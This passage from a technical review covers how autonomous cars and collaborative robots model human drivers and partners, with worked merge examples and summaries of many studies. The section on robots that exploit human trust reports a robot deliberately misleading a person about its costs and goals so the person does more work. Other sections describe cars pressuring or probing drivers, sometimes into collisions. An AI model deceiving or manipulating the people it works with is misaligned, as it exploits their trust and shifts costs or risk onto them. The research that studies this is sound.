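The researchers rewarded the car when the human driver went first, and its planner produced the reversing at intersections without a rule that called for it. A likely explanation is that the learned driver model penalizes being close to the other car, so entering the intersection scores higher once that car moves away. Reversing looks to a person like a signal meaning "after you," but the planner has no concept of signaling.

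Whether the car backs up depends on the situation. Dragan told Nextgov, in *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016), that it wouldn't do so on a highway. A programmer who relied on fixed rules would have to anticipate each such case.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, extend the method to drivers whose preferences the car doesn't know. The car keeps a probability $b(\theta)$ for each type of driver $\theta$ and updates it after every action it sees:

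$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto b_t(\theta)\, P(u_H \mid x, u_R, \theta)$$

The car also earns a bonus for reducing its own uncertainty, so it may act just to see how the driver reacts. Suppose half of all drivers are distracted, and attentive drivers yield to a merge 98% of the time while distracted drivers yield 50% of the time. The average is 74%, which makes merging worth −18.6, so the car should wait. It learns nothing by waiting, because both types hold their speed. But suppose that when the car edges toward the lane, attentive drivers slow down 90% of the time and distracted drivers 10%. If this driver slows, the chance that they are attentive rises from 50% to 90%, the chance that they will yield rises to 93%, and merging becomes worth about +2.5.

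Eight people drove in a simulator test of this idea, paying attention to the road in some runs and playing a game on a phone in others. The car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or inched into an intersection. It identified both attentive and distracted drivers more accurately this way than when it only observed them. When a driver seemed distracted, it backed off, for example by returning to its own lane.

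Such tests carry some risk, since the car has to get in the way of someone who may not be looking. Sadigh reports that in the experiments, the car's ordinary reward function sometimes led it dangerously close to the other vehicle, and even into collisions.

### Who leads and who follows

The nested problem makes the car the leader, but the driver can also lead by committing to hold speed so that the car waits. Each does better by leading, but they crash if both try. Choosing a leader determines which equilibrium to plan for only if the driver agrees about who leads.

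Researchers assign the roles differently. In *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, the vehicle already in the lane predicts how the joining vehicle would respond to being blocked or let in. The joining vehicle doesn't know whether the other is paying attention or what it intends, so it averages its payoffs over the possibilities. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) lets the designer decide what each driver can see. The automated car leads if the human driver sees its action before choosing; otherwise, the two choose simultaneously.

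Real merges probably don't have a fixed leader. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes them as quick and sometimes repeated negotiations in which the vehicles influence each other. It says researchers lack basic knowledge of how these negotiations unfold.

Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that the nested model makes the person a pure follower. In the model, the driver knows the car's plan in advance and never tries to influence it. This can make the car too aggressive, because it plans as if the driver will start making room before there is anything to react to.

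Their alternative is a longer game in which both sides keep choosing, in half-second steps over the next five seconds. At each step, the driver sees the car's current action but not its future plan, and gives a noisily rational response. The planner starts from the last step and works backward. For every possible state, it calculates the driver's likely response to each action, picks the car's best action and records how good the state is for each side. It then uses these values to solve the step before. The driver in this model therefore takes account of what the car will do next, and might close a gap now to discourage a merge a second later.

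This calculation is too slow for a detailed model of two vehicles, whose joint state has eight dimensions. Fisac and colleagues use a simpler model with three or four dimensions, such as the distance between the cars and their difference in speed. They calculate the value of each state in advance and store it in a table, which covers 226,800 states in the largest version. Their method, called hierarchical planning, adds a second planner that uses detailed vehicle dynamics but plans only half a second ahead, then takes the long-term value of the resulting state from the table.

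In simulation, the hierarchical car overtook a slower car and merged in front of it, while a car using only the short-range planner stayed behind. A longer planning horizon alone didn't explain the difference, because the short-range planner still failed when the researchers extended it to two seconds. Behind a driver who kept a constant slow speed, it braked abruptly because it kept predicting that the driver would speed up and get out of the way. When the researchers added the influence term from the 2016 method to the hierarchical car's short-range planner, the car tried to merge before it had finished overtaking and caused a collision.

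These results support the objection to pure followers, but all the human drivers were simulated. The hierarchical car used some tactics that people might not welcome. In one version, it first drove up close behind the other car, predicting that the driver would move over, and changed lanes itself only if that failed. Whether it overtook also depended on its confidence in the human model. It passed the other car with $\beta = 1$ but stayed behind with $\beta$ below 0.3.

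### Drivers who care about each other

A Nash planner looks for an equilibrium between the two sides' plans, so neither side has to be the leader. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues accept a leader–follower model for a four-way stop, where the first to arrive goes first, but argue that many traffic situations have no obvious leader.

A simple way to find an equilibrium is to let each side respond to the other's latest plan until neither changes. If the planner first assumes that the driver will hold speed, the car waits, the driver keeps holding speed, and the process stops. If it first assumes that the car will merge, the driver yields and the car completes the merge. The starting guess can therefore determine which equilibrium the planner finds. Because this back-and-forth can take too many rounds, Schwarting and colleagues instead write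 down the conditions that each player's best plan must satisfy and solve them all together. This saves time, but it is still a local search, so the planner may not find the equilibrium the driver has in mind.

Their other addition deals with a flaw in the selfish driver. A selfish driver who leads in the merge always holds speed, yet people often slow down to let strangers in. Psychologists use social value orientation to measure how much a person cares about someone else's reward compared with their own. Schwarting and colleagues express it as an angle $\varphi$:

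$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi)\, r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the driver's own reward, $r_2$ is the other driver's, and $g_1$ is what the driver tries to maximize. At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° the driver weighs both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver weighs only the other's. At −45° the driver is competitive and tries to do better than the other driver.

Suppose the driver leads in the merge example. Holding speed makes the car wait, which is worth 0 to both. Yielding lets the car merge, which is worth $-\cos(\varphi) + 10\sin(\varphi)$ to the driver. This is positive if $\varphi$ is above about 6°, so even a little concern for others changes the outcome. With these payoffs, a driver at −45° would rather crash into a merging car than yield, because the crash is worse for the car. Schwarting and colleagues also impose safety constraints, so their planner doesn't rely on rewards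 alone.

The car estimates $\varphi$ by predicting what a driver would do at different angles and seeing which prediction best matches the driver's actual path. The researchers tested this on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101 in California. The baseline treated other vehicles as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
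|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.00 |
| Nash game with selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| Nash game, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Nash game, angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

Modeling drivers as selfish players reduced the error by only 5%. Most of the improvement came from estimating how much they cared about each other. In one merge, however, the estimate for the second driver went from selfish to cooperative and back within seconds, as the driver opened a gap and then closed it. A stable personality trait wouldn't change that fast, so the estimate probably also reflects other things, such as when the driver noticed the merging car.

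Designers can make the car more considerate. Sun, Zhan and colleagues observe in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) that as cars get better at optimizing a selfish goal, they go from too conservative to too aggressive. The researchers add a penalty for any loss the car causes another driver. In the merge example, the driver loses 1 and the car gains 10, so a courteous car would still merge unless the penalty counted the driver's loss more than ten times as heavily as the car's gain.

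### Equilibrium planning in real time

The 2026 driving system *ReWAM* uses level-k reasoning because its designers considered a full equilibrium too slow to compute on the road. That objection is now weaker for two vehicles, since Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026) find an equilibrium in less than 50 milliseconds in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*. "Generalized" means that each side's choice limits what the other can do. If one car occupies the middle of an intersection, for example, the other can't plan to drive through it.

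Their planner scores each pair of plans by adding the most the car could gain by changing only its own plan to the most the driver could gain by changing only theirs. An equilibrium therefore scores 0. In the merge example, the pair in which the car waits and the driver yields scores 11, because the car could gain 10 by merging and the driver could gain 1 by holding speed.

The planner uses particle swarm optimization to find a low score quickly. It starts with a group of random candidate pairs and repeatedly moves each one toward the best position it has reached so far and the best that any candidate in the group has reached. It checks each pair against a random sample of alternatives instead of all of them, so a score of 0 shows only that none of the sampled alternatives was better. With 160 possible plans for each vehicle, the search took an average of 48.5 milliseconds over 100 runs.

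Naidja and colleagues tried the planner on a test track in Versailles, where an automated Renault Zoé and a human driver turned left across each other's paths. In one run, the car slowed to about 2 meters per second and crossed after the driver. In another, it crossed while the driver was still far away. The runs show that the planner works on a real vehicle, but neither tested whether the driver would give way when both tried to go first.

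Speed also doesn't determine which equilibrium to choose. Every equilibrium in the merge example scores 0, so the planner still needs a convention, an estimate of the driver's preferences or some sign of what the driver is about to do.

More vehicles make the problem much harder. If each vehicle has 160 possible plans, two vehicles have 25,600 combinations and five have more than 100 billion. In *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025) have the car select a few nearby road users as players. In simulated intersection crossings, this took less computation than a game with everyone, and led to less unnecessary waiting than the common method of playing a separate game with each road user. Schwarting and colleagues similarly treat two cars as players and 50 others as moving obstacles in one highway example.

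## The case for treating people as boundedly rational and adapting

The driver in a best-response model never misjudges a gap, looks at a phone or learns from earlier encounters with the same car. Some researchers keep the driver's goals and reactions but add random mistakes. Others model biases that most people share, such as overestimating a small risk, or how people change as they get to know the machine. These models can be more realistic, but the designer has to estimate how fallible or adaptable each person is.

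### How much noise the merge can tolerate

In noisy rationality, the usual model of random mistakes, a person chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta R_H}$, where a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable person. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on $\beta$ times the difference in reward. In the merge example, yielding is better by 49 if the car merges, so the driver yields with probability $1/(1 + e^{-49\beta})$. If the car waits, holding speed is better by only 1.

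| $\beta$ | Driver yields if car merges | Value of merging to the car | Driver yields if car waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 88% | −3.6 | 49% |
| 0.047 | 91% | 0 | 49% |
| 0.1 | 99% | +9.2 | 48% |
| 3 | almost 100% | +10 | 5% |

The car should merge rather than wait once $\beta$ exceeds $\ln(10)/49 \approx 0.047$, where the odds that the driver yields reach 10 to 1. A car that assumes $\beta = 0.1$ should merge and a car that assumes $\beta = 0.04$ should wait, although the driver would probably yield in both cases.

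The last column shows a weakness. Under this model, people often make mistakes with minor consequences and rarely make mistakes with serious ones. Suppose an engineer estimates $\beta$ from recordings in which drivers leave a gap for a waiting car 5% of the time. The estimate is about 2.9, which implies that drivers fail to yield to a merging car less than once in $10^{60}$ merges. Real drivers fail far more often, because a driver who hasn't seen the car will hold speed however bad the crash would be.

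Models of reaction time handle this kind of failure better. In the models Rahmani and colleagues describe, a driver accumulates noisy evidence of a hazard, such as how fast the car ahead grows in their field of view, and brakes once the evidence reaches a threshold. Most drivers brake in time, and crash risk depends on the rare late responses.

### Mistakes that most people make in the same direction

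Another limit of noisy rationality is that it predicts people will choose the worse of two actions at most half the time, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Short-sightedness is one reason people might prefer the worse action. Dragan describes people who take a mug from a robot in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they will have to change their grip to put it on a shelf. The model has the person maximize the reward of the current step only:

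$$u_H^{t*}(u_R^t) = \arg\max_{u_H^t} r(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

The robot looks further ahead and holds the mug so that the person's short-sighted choice also works well later. Suppose one grip has a discomfort of 1 at the handover and 8 at the shelf, and another has a discomfort of 2 at both. A short-sighted person takes the first grip, for a total of 9 instead of 4. If the robot's hand covers the part of the mug where the first grip would go, the person takes the second grip without planning ahead. In a user study of this method, the robot's grip led people to take objects in ways that better suited the later goal.

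People also have distorted views of risk. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example of choosing between a certain \$100 and an 80% chance of \$130. The gamble is worth \$104 on average, but people tend to take the \$100. The paper models them with cumulative prospect theory, a theory from behavioral economics that transforms both rewards and probabilities:

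$$v(R) = \begin{cases} R^{a} & \text{if } R \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-R)^{b} & \text{if } R < 0 \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If $a$ is below 1, each extra dollar feels less valuable than the one before. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses weigh more than gains. The function $w$ changes how likely an outcome feels, using the exponent $\gamma$ for gains and $\delta$ for losses. The model then puts the transformed expected reward into the noisy-rationality formula. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated $a = 0.88$ and $\gamma = 0.61$ in 1992. With these values, the 80% chance feels like 61%, the gamble scores 44, and the certain \$100 scores 58.

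Kwon and colleagues asked 30 drivers to imagine returning a rental car and reaching a yellow light. Stopping would mean a late fee, and running a red light would mean a \$500 fine. The light turned red 95% of the time in one version and 5% in the other. Most drivers chose to stop in both, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the light rarely turned red. The two models fit equally well when stopping was the better choice, but the risk-aware model fit significantly better when stopping was the worse choice. People weren't choosing carelessly in general, since they chose the better option 93% of the time when it was much better than the other.

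A second task tested whether the risk-aware model helps a robot work with people. A person and a robot arm stacked cups into either a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that fell about 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, so a robot that assumed people were noisily rational predicted they would build it and reached for the matching cup. But 75% of participants in the lab built the stable tower, and the robot got in their way. According to the Stanford AI Lab, teams finished faster with the risk-aware robot, and participants preferred it. Predicting the right tower helped, but a robot that only stored which tower most people build would have made the same prediction.

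### Level-k reasoning on the road

Level-k reasoning limits how many steps of "I think that you think" a person takes. Suppose at level 0 the car merges because its lane is ending, and the driver holds speed out of habit. At each higher level, the car and the driver each choose the best response to what the other does one level below.

| Level | Car | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Merges | Holds speed |
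| 1 | Waits, expecting the driver to hold speed | Yields, expecting the car to merge |
| 2 | Merges, expecting the driver to yield | Holds speed, expecting the car to wait |

A level-2 car merges safely in front of a level-1 driver but crashes with a level-2 driver, so more reasoning helps only if the car is right about how deeply the driver reasons. Rahmani and colleagues note that some drivers plan several steps ahead while others react to whatever is in front of them, and suggest estimating the mix from recordings of ordinary traffic. *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles* (2025) also models drivers with limited perception, using a hypergame, in which the players can have different ideas of what game they are playing.

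The 2026 driving system *ReWAM* builds the hierarchy into a neural network. At each level, the network predicts the paths of its own car and up to ten nearby road users over the next four seconds, basing each prediction on the others' predicted paths from the level below. Because rewards for real driving are hard to write down, the network learns from recordings and treats what each driver did as a best response to the others.

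On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a car's plans from 0 to 100 for safety, comfort and progress, its score rose from 90.03 with one level to 90.48 with two and 90.64 with four, and a fifth level added nothing. Compared with DriveLaW, the system it extends, it gained 4.6 points in the 553 scenarios with the most intense interaction and 1.5 points in scenarios with no interaction, so reasoning about other drivers probably explains only part of the improvement. NAVSIM replays recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, so a high score means that the car planned well around what drivers did in the recording, not that they would respond to a new maneuver as predicted.

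### People who adapt to the machine

People also respond differently depending on how the machine usually behaves. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) fitted simple linear models of how drivers in a simulator accelerated around an automated car. The responses differed significantly depending on whether the car yielded, refused to yield or reacted to the driver. A model fitted to drivers around a cautious car may therefore be wrong once engineers make the car more assertive.

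#### Bounded memory

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues study a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The robot knows the job will go better if it faces the door, but the person doesn't, and wants to turn the table the other way. In the model, the person remembers only the last few steps. If the robot has been following a different plan, the person switches to it with probability $\alpha$, called adaptability, and otherwise sticks with their own.

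The robot can't observe $\alpha$ directly, so it keeps a probability for each of five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five start equally likely, the average $\alpha$ is 0.5. When the person sticks with their own plan, the robot multiplies each probability by $1 - \alpha$ and rescales them to sum to 1. The average falls to 0.25, then to 0.17 after a second refusal. If the person had switched the first time, the average would have risen to 0.75. The robot gives way to people who seem unlikely to adapt and keeps pushing its plan with the rest.

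In an online test of this, 69 people clicked buttons to turn a simulated table. All of them preferred the worse direction at first. With the adaptive robot, 57% ended up following the robot's plan, compared with 26% in a group whose robot had first learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Part of that gap comes from the design, because a robot that has learned what a person prefers gives them less reason to switch. In a third group, the robot never gave way, so everyone had to follow its plan to finish. They rated it less trustworthy than the adaptive robot, and one called it "stubborn."

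In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot used a model in which people remember only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching plans at the same time, like two pedestrians who step the same way in a corridor. When someone returned to their original plan, the robot wrongly counted this as adapting to it, because its own last move had followed that plan. Modeling a three-step memory fixed the problem.

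#### Learning one thing at a time

People often adjust to a robot without copying its whole plan. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, gives the example of a person and a robot clearing a table together. The person puts cups in a blue bin while the robot picks up bottles. At first, the person doesn't know that the robot may knock the bin off the table, or that it can't lift the farther bottle when that bottle is full of water. A table in the paper shows how many objects they clear in a round.

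| | Person only clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot picks up nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot tries both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, people choose the best response to what they believe the payoffs are. At first they only clear cups. After seeing the robot try an action, they learn the true payoffs for that action with probability 0.9, but nothing about the payoffs for its other actions.

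With three rounds to play, this robot tries both bottles from the start, deliberately failing in the first round. It expects to earn 0, then 3.6, then 3.96, for a total of about 7.6. A rival robot that assumes people learn the whole table from any attempt starts with the nearest bottle, then tries both, and expects about 8.6. But people who have seen it pick up only the nearest bottle don't know that they need to empty the other one, so under the row-by-row model it should earn only about 4.6.

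In a study with 60 people, the row-by-row robot earned 42% more than the other robot, compared with the model's prediction of about 64%. When the experimenter told each robot what its partner had learned, the difference was 52%. Some people emptied the bottle before they had any reason to. Only 73% had learned the right response by the second round, rather than the 90% assumed in the model, though everyone had learned it by the third.

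#### Reading the robot's goals

People also infer a machine's goals. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) model a person who assumes that the robot pursues its own goal and isn't trying to influence the person's beliefs. In their example, a person and a robot set a table over two turns. Each can bring up to two plates per turn, and only one can carry at a time. Both get a point for every plate on the table at the end, but the robot loses $\theta_R u^2$ points for bringing $u$ plates, and the person loses $\theta_H u^2$.

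A robot with no interest in influencing the person would bring two plates if $2 - 4\theta_R > 1 - \theta_R$, or $\theta_R < 1/3$. The robot's true cost is 0.2, so it would bring two plates each turn, earning 2.4 while the person earned 4. Instead it brings one. The trusting person concludes that $\theta_R$ is between 1/3 and 1, and brings two plates on the next turn. The robot earns 2.8, and the person, whose own cost is 0.25, earns only 2.

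Even a fully rational person, who allows for the possibility of a trick, is fooled if they initially think every cost from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely. The trick fails on them only if they start out fairly sure that carrying plates is easy for the robot.

Ten volunteers tried a related task, balancing a pendulum on a screen with the robot's help. When the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start, people spent significantly more time controlling it, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time. They also tended to conclude, wrongly, that the robot's goal wasn't to keep it upright. In simulations of a person and a robot pushing a table, a robot using such tactics sometimes did worse than simpler planners if the person didn't learn from its actions, because it wasted effort pushing the wrong way.

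A robot can use the same model to inform people. Dragan describes a robot arm that reaches for one of two bottles and exaggerates its movement toward that bottle's side. The path is less efficient, but people work out the robot's goal sooner.

### Updating a belief about one person

The robot in the table-carrying task learned about adaptability by comparing the person's actions with those predicted for each value of $\alpha$. A car can learn about $\beta$ the same way, using the rule it uses to tell attentive drivers from distracted ones.

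Suppose a driver is equally likely to be reliable ($\beta = 0.1$), yielding to merging cars 99% of the time, or unreliable ($\beta = 0.02$), yielding 73% of the time. After the car sees the driver yield once to another car, the probability that the driver is reliable rises only from 50% to 58%. After three yields it is 72%, and merging becomes slightly worthwhile. But if the driver then holds speed in front of a merging car, the probability drops to 6%. It takes about twelve yields to offset one failure to yield, because reliable drivers rarely fail to yield.

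This calculation assumes that $\beta$ stays the same, but *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) points out that it may change when a driver takes back control from an automated system. A driver who suddenly notices a hazard can become much more alert within a single maneuver, so a model with fixed parameters may mispredict what they do. A low estimate of $\beta$ can also mean that the model has the person's goals wrong, so some planners treat a low estimate as a warning sign.

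Robots can also benefit from adapting to people's goals. In the route-planning experiment with 234 people described earlier, one version of the robot inferred which target a person was heading for and changed its plan before they got there. It did better than the version that waited until the person arrived.

These inferences can go wrong if people know the robot is learning from them. Dragan gives the example of a person showing a robot where rewards are. An expert goes straight to the nearest one, but a teacher visits two to show that both are valuable. A robot that mistakes the teacher for an expert may conclude that this person is bad at choosing a route.

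### Can these models explain anything?

One objection to the risk-aware model is that a model with enough parameters can fit any behavior. Noisy rationality has one parameter once the rewards are fixed, and the risk-aware model adds five. In an online version of the cup-stacking study, 84% of people chose the stable tower. The noisy model's best fit was close to an even split, while the risk-aware model matched the result almost exactly. However, the researchers scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them, and with only two options, the models had only one percentage to match.

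The risk-aware model could have matched other results too. With Tversky and Kahneman's values for $a$ and $\gamma$, it predicts that people will prefer the unstable tower, since a 20% chance feels like 26%. In a simulated follow-up, Kwon and colleagues showed that the model could also fit drivers who ran the light when they should have stopped. This flexibility, which they present as a strength, also makes the model's good fit to cautious drivers weak evidence for the theory.

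Different explanations can also fit the same choice. A driver who stops at a light that rarely turns red may overestimate the chance of a red light or just hate paying fines. Telling the driver the true odds would help only in the first case.

The best reply is to test the model by predicting choices that weren't used to fit it. In *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues did this with a robot that learns which arm positions a person finds comfortable. The robot hands over an object, observes where the person grabs it, and updates its estimate of the person's preferences, assuming that people usually choose comfortable grips. Five participants each did two sets of five training handovers, one for each of two ways of choosing what to hand over. The researchers then tested the models on 16 further handovers with the objects in different positions.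 Predictions improved with training, so what the models learned carried over to new situations. But the study was small, and each prediction concerned only which of two places a person would grab.

The table-clearing study offers a different kind of support because it set the learning probability at 0.9 in advance, so the model's predictions could fail. The model was too optimistic about the second round, but it correctly predicted that the rival robot would do worse. The risk-aware model could be tested similarly by fitting its parameters to drivers at the yellow light, then using them unchanged to predict which tower the same people build.

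## Which human models predict people well enough to plan with

The usual test of a human model is to hide the last few seconds of a recording, have the model predict the person's path, and measure the error. Very simple models of pedestrians have done surprisingly well on this test. Planning can require more, because a car may need to predict how a driver would respond to a merge unlike any in the recordings.

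### Pedestrians who keep walking

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) compared the constant-velocity forecast with neural networks on two standard datasets, ETH and UCY, which cover 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses. Each model received 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicted the next 4.8. Constant velocity used only the last two positions, yet its average error was 0.39 meters, against 0.44 for the best network that made a single prediction. Other networks produce 20 possible paths and are scored only on the closest. On that measure, constant velocity with random changes of direction had an average error of 0.28 meters, against 0.32 for the best network.

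This is partly because the networks had learned the layout of particular places. In four of the five scenes, most people walk across the picture, but in the fifth, most walk up and down it. A simple network trained on the other four had an error of 1.59 meters in the fifth. Training it on relative movements and randomly rotated paths cut the error to 0.30 meters.

Information about other people didn't help either. When Schöller and colleagues gave two networks the past paths of each person's 12 nearest neighbors, the predictions got worse. Even giving the networks the neighbors' true future paths, which no robot could know, didn't reduce the average error.

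Specialized networks have since outperformed simple rules. *TrajEvo* (2025), which uses a language model to evolve prediction rules, reports that a network called MoFlow beats the best rule it found. But among the simpler rules, constant velocity with random variation still came second, and more complicated ones generally did worse.

### Why neighbors seemed not to matter

*You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) measured how much each input contributed to the accuracy of leading prediction models. It used Shapley values, which measure an input's contribution by removing it and averaging the change in error over different combinations of the other inputs. On ETH-UCY, nuScenes (a driving dataset) and a Stanford campus dataset, almost all of the accuracy came from the person's or vehicle's own past path. A real neighbor contributed about as much as a random one inserted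 from elsewhere. Removing every neighbor from the input to one model, Trajectron++, raised its average error on ETH-UCY from 0.30 to only 0.31 meters.

On recordings of NBA games, by contrast, removing the neighbors raised Trajectron++'s average error by 36% and its final-position error by 69%. So the model could learn interactions when the data contained plenty of them. Makansi and colleagues point out that a contribution near zero doesn't prove that people ignore each other, because a model may fail to learn an influence that exists.

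Everyday recordings contain few interactions because people usually have room to keep going as they were, and interactions are brief. *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (2025) describes one benchmark dataset as mostly straight paths with sparse interactions. Averaging the prediction error over such data hides how well a model predicts interactions, which are the moments that matter to a planner. If a forecast is off by 0.4 meters in ordinary moments and by 2 meters in the 2% of moments when people interact, its average error is 0.43 meters. Halving the error during interactions lowers the average only to 0.41 meters.

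The pedestrian recordings also don't include a robot whose plan could change what people do. A constant-velocity model can therefore score well on them and still leave a robot stuck. *Winding Through* (2021) notes that such a model can't represent the cooperation that prevents the freezing robot problem.

### Learning the response without assuming goals

Learned conditional prediction takes the machine's plan as an extra input and learns directly from data how people respond. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) describes a version built with Waymo. An ordinary forecast gives $p(s^B \mid x)$, the probability of each path $s^B$ for driver B in scene $x$. The conditional forecast gives $p(s^B \mid x, s^A)$, the probability of each path for driver B given that car A takes path $s^A$.

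Recordings don't contain plans, so the researchers substituted the path car A went on to take. They gave the network this path and trained it to predict the other vehicles. They left the path out of 5% of the training examples so that the same network could also make ordinary forecasts. The training data covered 19 million driving scenes.

Comparing the two forecasts shows how much one vehicle matters to another. Tolstaya and colleagues average the difference over the paths that A might take:

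$$I(S^A, S^B) = \sum_{s^A} p(s^A)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\,p(S^B \mid s^A)\,\|\,p(S^B)\,\right]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $I$ is the mutual information. If a driver ignores the car, the score is 0. In the merge example, the noisily rational driver with $\beta = 0.05$ yields 92% of the time when the car merges and 49% of the time when it waits. If the car is equally likely to merge or wait, this driver's score is about 0.18 bits.

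Across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, knowing one vehicle's path reduced the error in predicting the other's by 10%. The reduction was 3% on a more lenient measure that counts only the closest of six predictions, and about 1% on Argoverse, a public dataset. These averages are small partly because vehicles rarely interact in most datasets.

Some of the improvement comes from shared causes rather than from drivers responding to each other. In one of the paper's examples, two cars in parallel lanes slow down for the same traffic light. If one car slows, the light has probably changed, so knowing that it slows improves the forecast for the other car. A planner could wrongly conclude that braking will make the car in the next lane brake too.

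Recordings of merges can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded encounters, 50 drivers voluntarily leave a gap and the waiting car takes it. Two other cars push in front of drivers who left no gap, and one of those drivers brakes. Drivers yielded in 51 of 52 merges, or 98%, which would make merging worth +7.9 in the earlier payoff table. But if half of all drivers brake for a car that pushes in, merging without a gap is worth −45. A network whose input includes the gap could learn the difference, but it has only two examples of merging without one, and its forecast may still be confident.

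#### Response maps from an experiment

An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by choosing how the car behaves. The 2026 response-map study by Broaddus and colleagues used data from 50 licensed drivers in a virtual-reality simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The drivers met an automated car at intersections with yield signs. One type of car always yielded, another never did, and a third decided when to go using a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers.

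A response map gives a driver's acceleration as a function of both vehicles' recent movements. Broaddus and colleagues used a linear one:

$$u_H[t] = w_H^\top \mathbf{x}_H[t] + w_R^\top \mathbf{x}_R[t] + b$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_H$ contains three seconds of positions for the driver's vehicle, and $\mathbf{x}_R$ contains the same for the automated car. Both end half a second earlier to allow for reaction time. Regression finds the weights $w_H$ and $w_R$ and the constant $b$. The map requires no reward function or assumption that the driver chooses well.

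The researchers sorted the encounters by intersection layout, type of car and who crossed first, and had enough data to fit 31 models. In 19 of them, as expected, the driver braked as the car approached, waited while it crossed and then accelerated. In one layout, drivers braked when the yielding car came close but accelerated toward the intersection when the car was the type that never yields, apparently because that car would soon be out of the way.

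The maps are less convincing as predictions. Every model had a mean squared error below 1 on encounters left out of the fitting. Acceleration ran from −1 to 1, so the maximum possible error was 4, but a model that always predicted zero would also have an error of no more than 1. The models were also fitted separately according to who crossed first, so a merging car would have to predict the order before it could use the maps to predict how drivers accelerate and brake.

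### Drivers with and without someone to react to

The clearest evidence about how people respond to each other comes from four intersections in Washington, D.C. In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each driver a cost function based on speed, comfort and distance from other vehicles, then compared three assumptions about how drivers take account of each other. In the Nash version, each driver's plan is a best response to everyone else's. In the independent version, each driver avoids the others but assumes they won't react. In the cooperative version, all drivers minimize their combined cost. The three versions use the same cost terms and solver, so differences in accuracy come mainly from these assumptions.

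The researchers predicted the movements of 819 vehicles, each time using models fitted without data from that vehicle's encounter. The models had each vehicle's route and starting state but no later positions, and predicted about eight seconds ahead.

| Average position error (meters) | All vehicles | Another vehicle to react to | No such vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
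| Cooperative | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |

Modeling mutual responses reduced the error by 0.47 meters, or 6%, when the driver had someone to react to, and by only 0.07 meters when there was nobody. Most of the remaining error was in timing, partly because the recordings didn't include the traffic lights. In a separate test, the models were given where each vehicle would end up but not when, and position error did not differ significantly between the approaches.

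In the same study's recordings of ordinary traffic, crossing vehicles usually stayed so far apart that Khakpour and colleagues couldn't estimate how strongly drivers avoid a predicted conflict. They then simulated 93 tighter encounters, with vehicles due to arrive within two seconds of each other, and 43% ended in a collision. Making the simulated drivers avoid conflicts ten times as strongly reduced this to 12%. Together, that adjustment and a stronger preference for smooth steering changed the error on recorded traffic by only 2%. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate on recordings but have very different collision rates in close encounters.

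### Theory of mind against a black box

A designer who decides to model people's responses must still choose whether to assume that people have goals. Swamy and colleagues compared the options in a simulation where they knew exactly how the human driver worked. A robot car was in the middle lane behind two slow trucks that blocked the middle and right lanes, and the human was behind the robot in the left or middle lane. To do well, the robot had to move left in front of the human, who would then slow down. It lost time if it waited for the human to pass.

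The theory-of-mind robot modeled the driver as maximizing a reward function, and learned that function's weights on features such as progress and distance from other cars. The black-box robot used a neural network trained to predict the driver's movements from both cars' recent history and the robot's plan. Both robots used their predictions to plan in the same way, and both started with data from a driver alone on the road. A third, model-free robot learned to drive by trial and error, without predicting the driver.

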